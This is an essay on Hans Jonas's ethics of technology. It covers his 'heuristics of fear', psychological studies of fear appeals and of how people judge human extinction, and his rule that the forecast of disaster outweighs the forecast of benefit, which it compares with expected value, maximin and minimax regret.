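Before people can judge a danger, they have to notice it and care about it. Jonas thought they would do neither unprompted when the danger lay centuries ahead. He therefore put two duties before any rule for choosing between policies. People must first form a concrete idea of the distant harm their technology could do, and then let that idea move them. He called this method the "heuristics of fear".

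Psychologists use "heuristic" for a rule of thumb that trades accuracy for speed. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that when Jonas called fear a heuristic, he also had in mind the word's Greek root, which means "to discover". On this reading, fear helps us find out what we value, because we often don't know until we are in danger of losing it.

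### Picturing the harm and feeling it

A farmer who diverted a stream could see his neighbor's field dry out. Nobody can see the remote effects of modern technology in this way, so somebody has to imagine them. To inform this imagining, Jonas hoped for a "comparative futurology", a science that would work out where different courses of action might lead. Dinneen notes that he thought philosophers should simply listen to biologists, meteorologists, economists and engineers about where nature's limits lie. The duty to picture distant harm requires only knowledge of what could happen, so it is easier to fulfill than the 1972 duty to seek knowledge equal to our power, which Jonas had thought out of reach.

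A vivid picture may still fail to move people. We fear for ourselves and our children without trying, but we will never meet the people of the twenty-fifth century, and their misfortunes will not affect us. Jonas wrote that the fate of such people does not by itself influence our feelings, but that it "ought" to. He therefore held that we must train ourselves to respond to it, through a new kind of *éducation sentimentale*. Otherwise the forecasts remain "food for idle curiosity or equally idle pessimism".

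Jonas gave feelings this role because he distinguished between what makes a duty valid and what gets people to carry it out. A smoker can accept every statistic about lung cancer and still light another cigarette. Jonas thought even a perfect proof of our duty to the future would be just as ineffective unless an "arc of sentiment" connected it to the will. But as Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) points out in *Heurystyka strachu*, Jonas based the obligation itself on a theory of being, not on fear. Readers who find his argument about purposes in nature unconvincing therefore can't use fear as a substitute proof.

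Jonas distinguished this fear from the kind that Thomas Hobbes had made the basis of politics. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people submit to a government because they are afraid of dying violently without one. People feel that fear for themselves, and it arises involuntarily. Jonas wanted "a spiritual sort of fear", which people cultivate deliberately and feel on behalf of others. In a later essay he described it as an anticipatory pity for future generations.

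The difference explains why Jonas worried less about nuclear war than many of his contemporaries. The leaders who would start such a war and the citizens who would have to fight it can expect to die in it, so he thought ordinary fear would mostly keep them from it. Ordinary fear does not help against a slow catastrophe, such as the exhaustion and pollution of the planet, because the people who benefit from cheap energy today will be dead before the worst of the damage arrives.

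### Why Jonas started with evil

Jonas started from evils to avoid rather than a wonderful future to work toward, because he thought we recognize evil more easily than good, find it harder to ignore, and disagree about it less. Citizens who disagree about what makes a city good will agree that a city with cholera in its water is in a bad way. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote, and he concluded that moral philosophy should consult our fears before our wishes.

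But we may need some idea of the good to recognize an evil. Jonas himself made this point in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes. He wrote that to diagnose a disaster we need some notion of what would not be one, just as the idea of illness implies an idea of health. This is compatible with learning what matters through fear if the notion can be implicit. A patient knows that something is wrong long before he could define health, and he may first think about health because he is ill.

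If this is how fear teaches us, though, it can only reveal values we already hold, including bad ones. A slaveholder who dreaded abolition learned from his fear how much he valued owning slaves. Jonas acknowledged that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared", and that the opposite of what we fear most is not necessarily what we should most desire. This is why he called fear an extremely useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last one. Fear suggests that something valuable may be at stake, and we then have to work out whether it is.

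### Heuristic casuistry

Casuistry is the practice of applying moral principles to particular cases. Casuists ordinarily start with a principle they already accept, such as the rule against stealing, and ask whether it applies to a starving man who takes a loaf. Jonas proposed what he called heuristic casuistry, in which we start by imagining a future case, notice that we recoil from it, and then look for a principle that would explain why.

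Suppose, to use an example that is not Jonas's, that a government could add a substance to the drinking water that made people unable to grieve. It would harm nobody and would remove a good deal of misery, but many people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong. When they asked themselves why, they might conclude that grief is part of loving someone, and that no government may take away people's capacity for love to make them more comfortable. Few of them would have thought of this principle before hearing the example.

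No such substance exists, and perhaps none ever will, but this doesn't affect the principle. Jonas held that a forecast can be only probable while the moral truth it reveals is certain, because the forecast illustrates that truth rather than proving it. He was right that the moral truth doesn't depend on the forecast, since the judgment is only that if anyone did this, it would be wrong. Law professors test their students with cases that never happened, and nobody thinks this makes the lessons less reliable.

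It is harder to see why the principle should be *certain*. The argument shows only that doubts about the forecast don't make the principle doubtful, and there might be other reasons to doubt it. Jonas left open whether its final authority comes from the self-evidence of reason, from faith or from a "metaphysical decision of the will". According to Dinneen, the certainty arises from our awareness of what is at stake in the imagined case. But a vivid case can mislead us. When Edward Jenner began to vaccinate people against smallpox with matter from cowpox, some contemporaries were horrified at the mixing of human and animal, and a cartoon of 1802 showed cows bursting out of the patients' bodies. A principle about human integrity derived from that horror would have been wrong.

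A principle discovered this way also specifies only what must not happen, not how likely a given policy is to cause it, so Jonas needed a separate rule for conflicting forecasts.

### What it means to say that people ought to be afraid

A duty to feel something sounds odd, since people can't usually produce feelings on command. Ferguson considers what the climate activist Greta Thunberg was demanding when she told her audience at Davos in 2019, "I want you to panic". He describes three familiar things that "you ought to be afraid" can mean. The first is that fear fits the facts, unlike a child's fear of monsters under the bed. The second is that fear would be useful. A scuba diver in trouble really is in danger, but panic will make it harder for her to reach the surface safely. The third is that a good person would be afraid. We judge feelings in this way when we think badly of someone who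 delights in other people's misfortunes.

According to Ferguson, Jonas thought that the prospects really are terrible, that fear helps people to act, and that we should cultivate a character open to fear. None of these claims quite explains Jonas's instruction to "summon up" fear by an effort of reason and imagination. Ferguson interprets this as a demand to perform an act, namely to imagine the harm in a way that engages our feelings and may change them.

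Jonas gets the psychology from Aristotle, who defined fear in the *Rhetoric* as a pain or disturbance that comes from imagining a future evil. Aristotle thought that imagination, unlike sight, is at least partly up to us, because we can picture things that are not there. We can't decide to be afraid, but we can decide what to think about. A driver who once nearly crashed at an intersection can recall the moment whenever she approaches it, and she will drive more carefully even if she doesn't feel the full terror again. So people can meet Jonas's demand, at least in part.

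Aristotle also observed that people don't fear what is far off, and that the rich and powerful tend to fear too little. In the *Politics* he advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on their guard. Jonas asks citizens to do this for themselves. The comparison is a reconstruction, not a claim about influence, since Jonas said in his memoirs that Aristotle had played little role in his thinking.

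Ferguson's interpretation makes the demand reasonable but also more modest. If somebody tells me I ought to be afraid, I have a reason to imagine the danger and examine my reaction. Whether I should stay afraid then depends, as usual, on whether the fear is fitting, useful or virtuous. Ferguson adds that people often make such demands on behalf of a group, to bring others' feelings into line with its own. Jonas did so when he wrote that "we" must not permit what the future holds. A movement against immigration can apply the same kind of pressure as a climate movement, so the pressure is not evidence that the fear is justified.

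Ferguson also doubts that fear is as necessary as Jonas thought, because people can understand a duty, and perhaps act on it, without feeling any emotion. Jonas might answer that we are so used to ignoring the future that only a powerful emotion will make us take it seriously. As Ferguson says, this begins to sound like armchair psychology.

### Experiments on frightening messages

Psychologists have tested part of the claim. In a typical "fear appeal" experiment, researchers show people a frightening message, for instance about smoking, and see whether their attitudes, intentions or behavior differ from those of a comparison group. Dolores Albarracín, Melanie Tannenbaum and their colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of such experiments from 1962 to 2014. It covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people, the University of Illinois reported in *There is something to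 fear* (2015).

On average, fear appeals worked, but the effect was fairly small, at 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages had more effect when they depicted the danger as severe and likely to strike the audience, when they reassured people that they could do something about it, and when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly. Albarracín, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say*, said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfired".

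Other researchers are less confident. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces the worry to a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who found that frightened people may stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or play down the threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Changing what people think is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behavior. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw a flipchart without one.

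These experiments are weak evidence about fear for distant generations. Most of the messages warn people about dangers to themselves, so the fear they produce is closer to Hobbes's than to the one Jonas wanted. The messages also work best when a single action, such as getting a vaccine, will remove the danger, and no single action can preserve the conditions for human life. Jonas needed a disposition that would last for decades and lead people to make repeated sacrifices for results they would never see.

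Research on climate messages is somewhat closer to Jonas's concern. Ferguson cites a 2001 study of communication about carbon dioxide, in which Anneloes Meijnders and colleagues concluded that fear appeals may prompt people to think critically. That would fit Jonas's view that fear should start people thinking. But climate change also threatens people who are alive now, so a frightened participant may be worried about her own home rather than about future generations.

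A more basic problem with using persuasion studies to test Jonas is that they measure whether a frightening message gets people to do what its designers already wanted, whereas Jonas proposed fear as a way to find out what we should want. An experiment might show that a frightening film reduces support for nuclear power, but this would give us no reason to think the support was mistaken.

### Experiments on how bad extinction would be

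If evil forces itself on our attention, people should readily see what would be so bad about the end of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested something close to this with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent and everybody dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because humanity can recover from a catastrophe that leaves survivors, but not from extinction.

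Most participants disagreed with Parfit. Their answers also varied a good deal between randomly assigned versions of the question. The table shows the share of participants with the expected ranking who thought the step to extinction was the greater one.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
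| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants will eventually live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855. All the differences from the ordinary version were statistically significant except the American result on sterility, which fell just short of significance. Of the 28 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 gave Parfit's answer to the ordinary version.

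Schubert and colleagues think that people feel so strongly for the victims that they concentrate on the deaths, and by that measure killing 80 percent of people does most of the harm of killing everybody. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, more people notice that something else is lost. This is a problem for Jonas because the evil that people perceive most easily, the suffering of individuals, may distract them from the one he cared about most, the end of humanity.

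The reminder, on the other hand, supports Jonas's duty to picture the distant future. A few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who gave Parfit's answer. These sentences were not especially frightening and stated only that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction. So at least some people can take the future into account without first being taught to fear, although answering a survey question is much easier than making a sacrifice such as giving up a car.

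The utopian version had the largest effect, but it also changed the facts. If the future will be wonderful, extinction destroys more, so it makes sense to judge it worse. The result shows that people care about the quality of the future when they judge extinction, but not that hope teaches us more than fear does. Since Jonas's duty does not depend on happiness, his view on this point is further from common opinion than he might have hoped.

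In a later set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked why people who think extinction is bad don't give it a higher priority. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of participants said extinction within a century would be bad. One of the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly was a duty to protect future generations, which is close to Jonas's own reason. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

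Low estimates of the danger don't explain this ranking. The median American thought there was a 5 percent chance of extinction this century, and the median Chinese participant thought it was 15 percent. But they said the chance would have to be about 30 and 40 percent, respectively, before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half to consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction that people considered high enough for top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. It had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and things like schools and hospitals. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes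 did not change these priorities either.

Jonas might say he expected this, because calculation without feeling does not move the will. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because neither experiment included a group that the researchers tried to frighten. It is also unclear whether the participants' priorities were wrong. Some may have thought that helping people who are suffering now is more urgent, a possibility the researchers acknowledge they did not examine rigorously.

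### When fear misleads or numbs

The usual complaint about fear is that it makes people judge badly. They fear plane crashes more than car journeys, and frightened crowds have believed many falsehoods. Jonas's best defense is that he used fear only to raise questions, and a false alarm does little harm if people then examine it calmly. But fear can also affect the examination. Aristotle compared people overcome by strong emotion to dogs that bark at a knock on the door before finding out whether it is a friend. Someone who has trained himself for years to fear for the future may not be the best judge of whether a particular fear is justified.

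Fear can also paralyze people. Ferguson lists despair, fatigue, resentment and stubborn denial among its possible effects, and he thinks it would be reckless to demand fear of people while ignoring these effects. Jonas could reply that people can leave fear behind once it has made them see what is at stake and act. Ferguson answers that Jonas says very little about how people get from fear to action, and that fear can end in other ways. Aristotle thought that fear makes people deliberate only while they still have some hope of safety, because nobody deliberates about a hopeless case. The experiments on fear appeals fit this view, since the messages worked better when they included something people could do. Anyone who wants to use Jonas's method should therefore describe how people could avoid the disaster as well as the disaster itself.

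Ferguson also asks who is supposed to be afraid, and how much. Jonas made no exceptions, so his demand seems to apply even to children and to people who find it unusually hard to make themselves feel such fear. It would be strange to require a ten-year-old to fear for people living centuries from now. Jonas's own theory suggests a better answer. He thought that responsibility comes from power, so the duty to imagine distant harm should fall most heavily on those who can do something about it, such as ministers and the heads of large companies. On Aristotle's account of fear, however, powerful people are also the least likely to be afraid.

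Relying on fear is also politically dangerous, because a government can use its citizens' fear to take away their freedom. Ferguson notes that several scholars have accused Jonas of entertaining authoritarian solutions, and that Jonas did not back down. He wrote in his memoirs that certain limits on freedom would be essential for humanity's survival.

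## The rule that the worse forecast gets more weight

Fear can show people what they stand to lose, but a government deciding whether to build something usually has several forecasts, some alarming and some reassuring. In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of his main work, Jonas (1979) worried that people could pick the forecast that suits their interests, since nobody can be certain about the distant future. Or they could reject all the forecasts, say that we know too little to give up a definite benefit for an uncertain one, and trust later generations to deal with any trouble. Either way, they don't act on what they have learned from fear until it may be too late.

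Jonas argued that when the stakes are very large and forecasts conflict, the prediction of disaster should get more weight than the prediction of benefit. In the English edition, as Dinneen quotes it, this "pragmatic rule" is "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

The rule has two limits. First, it applies only to ventures that could end or ruin human life as a whole. In private life Jonas recommended the opposite, because people who brood over remote hopes and fears find it harder to act well now. Second, the forecast must have some basis. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) quotes a passage in which Jonas gives priority to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", which he distinguishes from "mere fearful fantasies". Such possibilities outrank our hopes even when the hopes are just as well grounded.

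### Acting on a forecast without believing it

The rule can sound like an instruction to believe the worst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces to Jonas the idea that evidence of serious harm should count for more than evidence of safety. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who discount evidence in only one direction will end up with distorted beliefs. For example, a toxicologist who gave every worrying result twice the weight of every reassuring one would overestimate the danger of many chemicals.

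Jonas partly invites this complaint, because he first says that we should give more credence to prophecies of doom. But he then says that we should treat some doubtful dangers as certain when we *decide*. He presents this as the reverse of Descartes' method. Descartes, looking for something he could not doubt, treated whatever he could doubt as false, but he did not come to believe that he had no hands. Jonas is likewise proposing a policy for making decisions, and we can follow it without believing that the dangers are certain.

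Rendall reads him this way too, and adapts an example from the economist Martin Weitzman to show that such a policy can be sensible. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at one in ten thousand, and another puts it at one in a thousand. You think there is a 60 percent chance that the first adviser is right and a 40 percent chance that the second is. Insurance costs $200, and you value the payout at $500,000. If you used only the first adviser's figure, the insurance would be worth $50 to you and you would turn it down. If you weight both figures by their probability of being right, the chance of a fire is 0.046 percent and the insurance is worth $230, so buying it makes sense even though you think the second adviser is probably wrong.

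This ordinary arithmetic gives Jonas only some of what he wanted, since by the same reasoning you should decline the insurance if it costs $300. He wanted the pessimistic forecast to prevail in the largest matters whatever we had to give up, and he needed further reasons to justify that.

### Why disaster comes first

Jonas compared a great technical venture to shooting at a target, where there is one way to hit the bull's-eye and countless ways to miss. In small matters we can tolerate many misses for the sake of an occasional hit, but in the largest and most irreversible matters we can't tolerate any. Evolution works by small steps and never risks everything at once, so it can make innumerable mistakes and keep the few changes that succeed. Modern technology compresses those steps into a few enormous ones, which leaves little time to correct errors.

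Jonas's comparison is right about learning from mistakes, but it wrongly suggests that failure is more likely because there are more ways to fail. Engineers don't act at random. There are far more ways to crash an airliner than to land it, yet nearly all airliners land. They are safe largely because investigators studied earlier crashes. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it.

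His next reason is that technical developments gain a momentum of their own. People start them for an immediate purpose, and the results then determine what they have to do next. Jonas wrote that we are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second and all later ones. A city that builds its suburbs around the car (the example is not his) can't easily go back to trams, because by then the shops, schools and jobs are in the wrong places. So the time to worry is at the beginning, when we know least about the results.

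Governments have sometimes overcome this momentum, though. They phased out most leaded petrol and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, both after decades of use. Stopping can also be hard to reverse, since a country that closes its reactors loses the engineers who knew how to run them. Jonas's point gives us a reason to ask how easily we could abandon each technology, but it doesn't show that the answer is always the same.

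Jonas's remaining reason is that we would be gambling with an inheritance from evolution, the human ability to tell truth from falsehood and good from bad. Someone who proposes to remake humanity because he finds it inadequate is human himself, so by his own account we shouldn't trust his judgment. If he claims that his judgment is sound, he concedes that the inheritance is good enough to keep. He could also say that nothing is sacred and that he is merely playing. Jonas found no contradiction in that, but he thought nobody would entrust humanity's fate to such a person.

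The dilemma overlooks that people can recognize particular defects in their own reasoning without declaring all of it worthless, just as a short-sighted man can see well enough to know that he needs glasses. Jonas is more convincing about changes to the power of judgment itself. If the glasses altered the man's idea of what it is to see clearly, he couldn't tell whether they had helped. Jonas concluded that no gain could be worth risking our power of judgment, and that we can't weigh its loss against finite benefits. He answered the charge of pessimism by saying that the real pessimists are those who consider what we have so poor that they would risk anything to improve it.

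These reasons don't all support the same rule. If errors are hard to correct and developments hard to stop, a competent forecaster will already have made the forecast gloomier, so giving the bad forecast more weight for those reasons would count them twice and exaggerate the danger. Only the last reason, the value of what we could lose, could justify letting the bad forecast prevail *after* the forecaster has taken everything into account. Jonas developed this reason by turning to the ethics of gambling.

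### What we may stake

Strictly speaking, we shouldn't bet what isn't ours, but nobody could live by that rule because almost everything we do affects other people in ways we can't fully foresee. Jonas pointed out that this is true of doing nothing as well. He accepted that everyone who acts takes on some guilt, and asked only that people not be reckless. A person may be careless with his own money or even his own life, but he may not risk something important to others for something trivial.

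Jonas thought that no one may risk everything others have for his own benefit, even to save his life. A statesman, however, may sometimes lead his country into a war that could destroy it, but only to escape a terrible future, never to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. Tiarsmith stresses that this separates war from technology in Jonas's account. The statesman is trying to save something, while new technology is usually meant to improve on what we already have, so Jonas thought the statesman's excuse did not apply to it.

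The distinction between rescue and improvement depends on where one starts. A new fertilizer is an improvement for a farmer with full barns but a rescue for a family whose crop has failed. Jonas spoke of progress as going beyond what is necessary, which was easier to say in New York in the 1970s than in a country where a fifth of children died before they were five. He could reply that we should look for safer ways to feed the family than gambling with the whole species, which is a good reply where such ways exist.

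For Jonas, a statesman may risk his nation, because humanity will go on if he loses and he can presume that his people consent. But he may not use any means that could annihilate humanity, even to save his country, because he can't presume the consent of the unborn. Jonas thus arrived at the axiom behind the rule, that we must never stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

Jonas also compared humanity to a patient choosing between a promising operation that could kill him and drugs that merely keep his disease in check. The patient may choose the operation, he held, but humanity must take the safer course. Rendall gives a case in which even a single patient should choose the safer treatment. One medicine will relieve her acne, while another has a 90 percent chance of curing it and a 10 percent chance of killing her. No sane doctor would prescribe the second, even though only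 it could produce the best result and it probably would.

### How this differs from Pascal's wager

Jonas saw that his rule resembles Pascal's wager on an infinite heavenly reward, but he thought Pascal was wrong to treat what a pious person gives up as small. If there is no afterlife, this life is the only one we have, and Jonas said that even a brief existence is infinitely large compared with nothing. Someone who takes the wager might therefore suffer an infinite loss for a reward that may not exist.

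Unlike Pascal's wager, Jonas's rule forbids us to risk ending up with nothing. It compares wholly unacceptable outcomes with more or less acceptable ones, all in this world. It also states a duty, whereas Pascal appealed to self-interest.

But Jonas also spoke of infinite losses, and any chance of an infinite loss, however small, makes the expected loss infinite. Rendall quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's example of a man who ignores Pascal's wager and goes for a hamburger instead. There is some chance that he will come to believe in God anyway, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. Likewise, if extinction is infinitely bad and every policy has some chance of leading to it, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses gives us no reason to choose one policy over another.

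Rendall's solution is to treat the loss of humanity as enormous but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and a small chance of extinction can still outweigh almost any benefit. Rendall thinks people who care about consequences should adopt Jonas's imperative as a rule of thumb, because they will do better by ruling out gambles with humanity's survival than by calculating each one. Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Complex Technology, Complex Calculations* also uses Pascal's wager to defend precaution and to identify conditions under which precautionary reasoning is valid.

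Jonas would probably have rejected Rendall's defense of his rule, because a rule of thumb gives way when someone shows that breaking it would do more good, and Jonas meant his to hold unconditionally. He can avoid the problem with infinity another way, by prohibiting gambles that risk extinction without assigning extinction a value, much as the law prohibits murder without assigning a value to the victim's life.

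### The rule beside other decision rules

Let v(a, s) be the value of option a if the world is in state s, and let p(s) be the probability of that state.

- Expected value: choose the option with the largest sum of p(s) × v(a, s) over all states.
- Maximin: choose the option whose smallest v(a, s) is largest. In other words, pick the one with the least bad worst case.
- Gardiner's restricted precautionary principle: use maximin, but only under the conditions given below.
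- Priority of the bad forecast: let D be the set of outcomes in which human life ends or is no longer genuinely human. Reject every option that has a well-grounded possibility of leading to D, and choose among the rest on other grounds.

Jonas didn't put his rule in symbols, and it becomes stronger over the course of his discussion. Giving a forecast "more weight" could mean counting each possible disaster ten times and then adding up as usual. By the end, however, he lets the bad forecast decide the matter, because only a veto is consistent with an axiom stated as "never".

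Maximin resembles the veto but applies to every choice, including those with little at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first, because 6 is more than 5, even if the bad state has only a 1 percent chance. Jonas's rule does not apply to such a choice.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to reserve maximin for the cases where it makes sense. Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he would apply it only when we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. He thinks this restricted principle captures our intuitions about central cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues instead that a handful of different practices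 from navigation, taken together, match those intuitions better than any single principle.

Gardiner and Jonas differ most over probabilities. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports that people generally think the precautionary principle does not apply when precise quantitative predictions are available. Gardiner's version has this limit, but Jonas's axiom applies whether or not we know the probabilities.

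### Illustration: a one percent chance of ruin

Suppose a project has a 99 percent chance of a gain of 100 and a 1 percent chance of ruin, which we count as a loss of L. If we refrain, things stay as they are, at 0. The expected value of the project is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × L = 99 − 0.01L.

This is negative only if L is greater than 9,900. Someone who uses expected value will therefore go ahead if ruin is 9,000 times as bad as one unit of gain is good, and refrain if it is 10,000 times as bad. If the gain rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 99,000.

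If "ruin" means the end of genuine human life, Jonas's rule forbids the project whatever the value of L and however large the gain. One advantage is that we don't have to put a number on human extinction, since nobody knows how to choose between 9,000 and 10,000. The rule doesn't apply if "ruin" means only that the investors lose their money, so in that case they can calculate as usual.

Maximin also requires us to refrain, but it would do so even if L were 1, so we would have to turn down a 99 percent chance of winning 100 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, because we know the probabilities. If we didn't, it would lead to the same conclusion as Jonas's rule, provided that ruin is a realistic prospect and we could do without the 100.

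The case for a veto becomes stronger when people repeat the gamble. If each project carries an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 of them is about 37 percent (0.99^100), even though every planning committee could truthfully report that its own project was 99 percent safe. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving all 100, we would have to keep the risk of each to about one in ten thousand.

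Maximizing expected value doesn't automatically prevent this. If L is 5,000, each project has an expected value of 49 and so looks worth doing. The series, if it stops when ruin comes, has an expected value of about 3,100, because the gains made beforehand still count. A maximizer would approve it knowing that it will probably end in ruin. He can answer that 5,000 is far too low a figure for the end of humanity, and he is surely right, but then the decision depends entirely on the choice of L. Small risks accumulate in this way, as Jonas said the effects of technology do.

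### When refraining is dangerous too

The example has so far assumed that refraining from the project is safe. Suppose instead that refraining carries a 0.5 percent chance of the same ruin, perhaps because the project would have protected us from a threat. The project is still twice as likely to end in ruin, but the veto forbids both options because each has a well-grounded possibility of ending that way.

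Jonas's remarks on the statesman suggest a way to choose when every option endangers humanity. If people may risk everything to escape the worst evil, then perhaps we may choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin. This goes beyond what he wrote. He forbade the statesman any means that could annihilate humanity, but he was thinking of someone trying to save a nation, not humanity itself. Under the extended rule, if refraining carries a 0.5 percent chance of ruin and going ahead carries a 1 percent chance, we should refrain. If refraining carries a 2 percent chance instead, we should go ahead.

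| Rule | Refraining is safe | Refraining has a 0.5% risk | Refraining has a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Refrain if L is over 9,900 | Refrain if L is over 19,800 | Go ahead |
| Maximin | Refrain | Tie | Tie |
| Jonas's veto | Refrain | Forbids both | Forbids both |
| Smallest chance of ruin | Refrain | Refrain | Go ahead |

Maximin ends in a tie because the worst case is now the same whether we pursue the project or refrain. The usual tiebreaker, comparing the next-worst outcomes, favors the project even where refraining is safer. Without probabilities, Gardiner's principle does no better, because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

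Only the rules that use probabilities still give sensible advice, and small differences in probability matter a great deal over time. The chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 61 percent if the risk per round is 0.5 percent, 37 percent if it is 1 percent, and 13 percent if it is 2 percent. Jonas hoped his rule would spare us from relying on uncertain forecasts, but it does so only when one of the options is safe.

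### Catastrophes on both sides

Dangers are easy to imagine on both sides. In an example that Rendall repeats, the philosopher Neil Manson supposes that cutting greenhouse gas emissions causes a worldwide depression, which brings to power militarist governments that start a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid something, then cutting emissions is forbidden because it might lead to nuclear war, and not cutting them is forbidden because of climate change. Pascal's wager has the same problem, because some other god might punish people for worshipping the wrong one.

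The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized the objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who vividly pictures a reactor accident may never think of the danger to miners and the smoke that come with burning coal instead.

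Jonas said that inaction is a way of acting, so he can't reply that refraining is always innocent. Tiarsmith adds that a world without modern technology might be unable to stop an asteroid.

Jonas's best reply to Manson is that the rule covers only well-grounded dangers. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Nobody has comparable evidence that wind farms lead to nuclear war. Rendall makes this argument and adds that, for most actions, we have no more reason to fear taking them than not taking them, so the far-fetched stories cancel out. For a few risks they don't, and we can then use precaution to decide what to do.

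This answers Sunstein's objection in the silly cases, but not in the serious ones, where there is good evidence of danger on both sides and we have to ask which danger is greater. Sunstein himself supported a narrower form of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities we can't estimate, and he wanted regulators to consider the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves. Jonas's rule works best as a principle of this kind.

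### Very small probabilities

Bertrand Guillaume interprets Jonas as concerned with worst cases whose probability is not decisive, so a disaster need only be possible for the rule to apply. Jonas does write that mere possibilities of humanity's ruin are unacceptable risks. But a few pages earlier he requires the possibilities to be serious and sufficiently well-grounded, and only that version of the rule could be followed in practice.

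A case from after Jonas's death shows how the requirement works. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the earth. The critics had described a possibility without good grounds for it.

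There can be good grounds for taking a threat seriously even if it is improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the precautionary principle by the philosopher David Resnik. He asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, for example that it coheres with other knowledge or resembles known cases. He allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it is almost impossible.

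This helps when nobody can estimate the odds, but a problem remains when someone can. Suppose physicists knew exactly how an experiment could destroy the earth, and calculated the chance at one in a trillion trillion. The possibility would be as well grounded as anything in science. Jonas's veto would forbid the experiment even if it were certain to lead to a cure for cancer. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the delay would very likely expose humanity to larger risks. A workable rule must set a probability below which we can ignore even a well-understood danger, and Jonas did not give one.

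### The cost of forgone benefits

A rule based only on the worst outcome leaves out the benefits people give up by being careful. Economists and philosophers can count this loss with the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The "regret" of a choice is the difference between what we get and the best we could have got in the same circumstances. In the illustration above, where refraining is safe, the greatest regret of going ahead is L and the greatest regret of refraining is the missed gain of 100, so under this rule we should refrain once L exceeds 100.

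Two cautious rules can lead to opposite decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. It would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

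| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, we should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if we treat the lake. Under minimax regret, we should treat the lake, because the maximum regret is 5 if we treat it and 7 if we don't. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he favors maximin. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. They also recommend measures that do some good even if the danger turns out not to be real, such as steps against climate change that also reduce local pollution.

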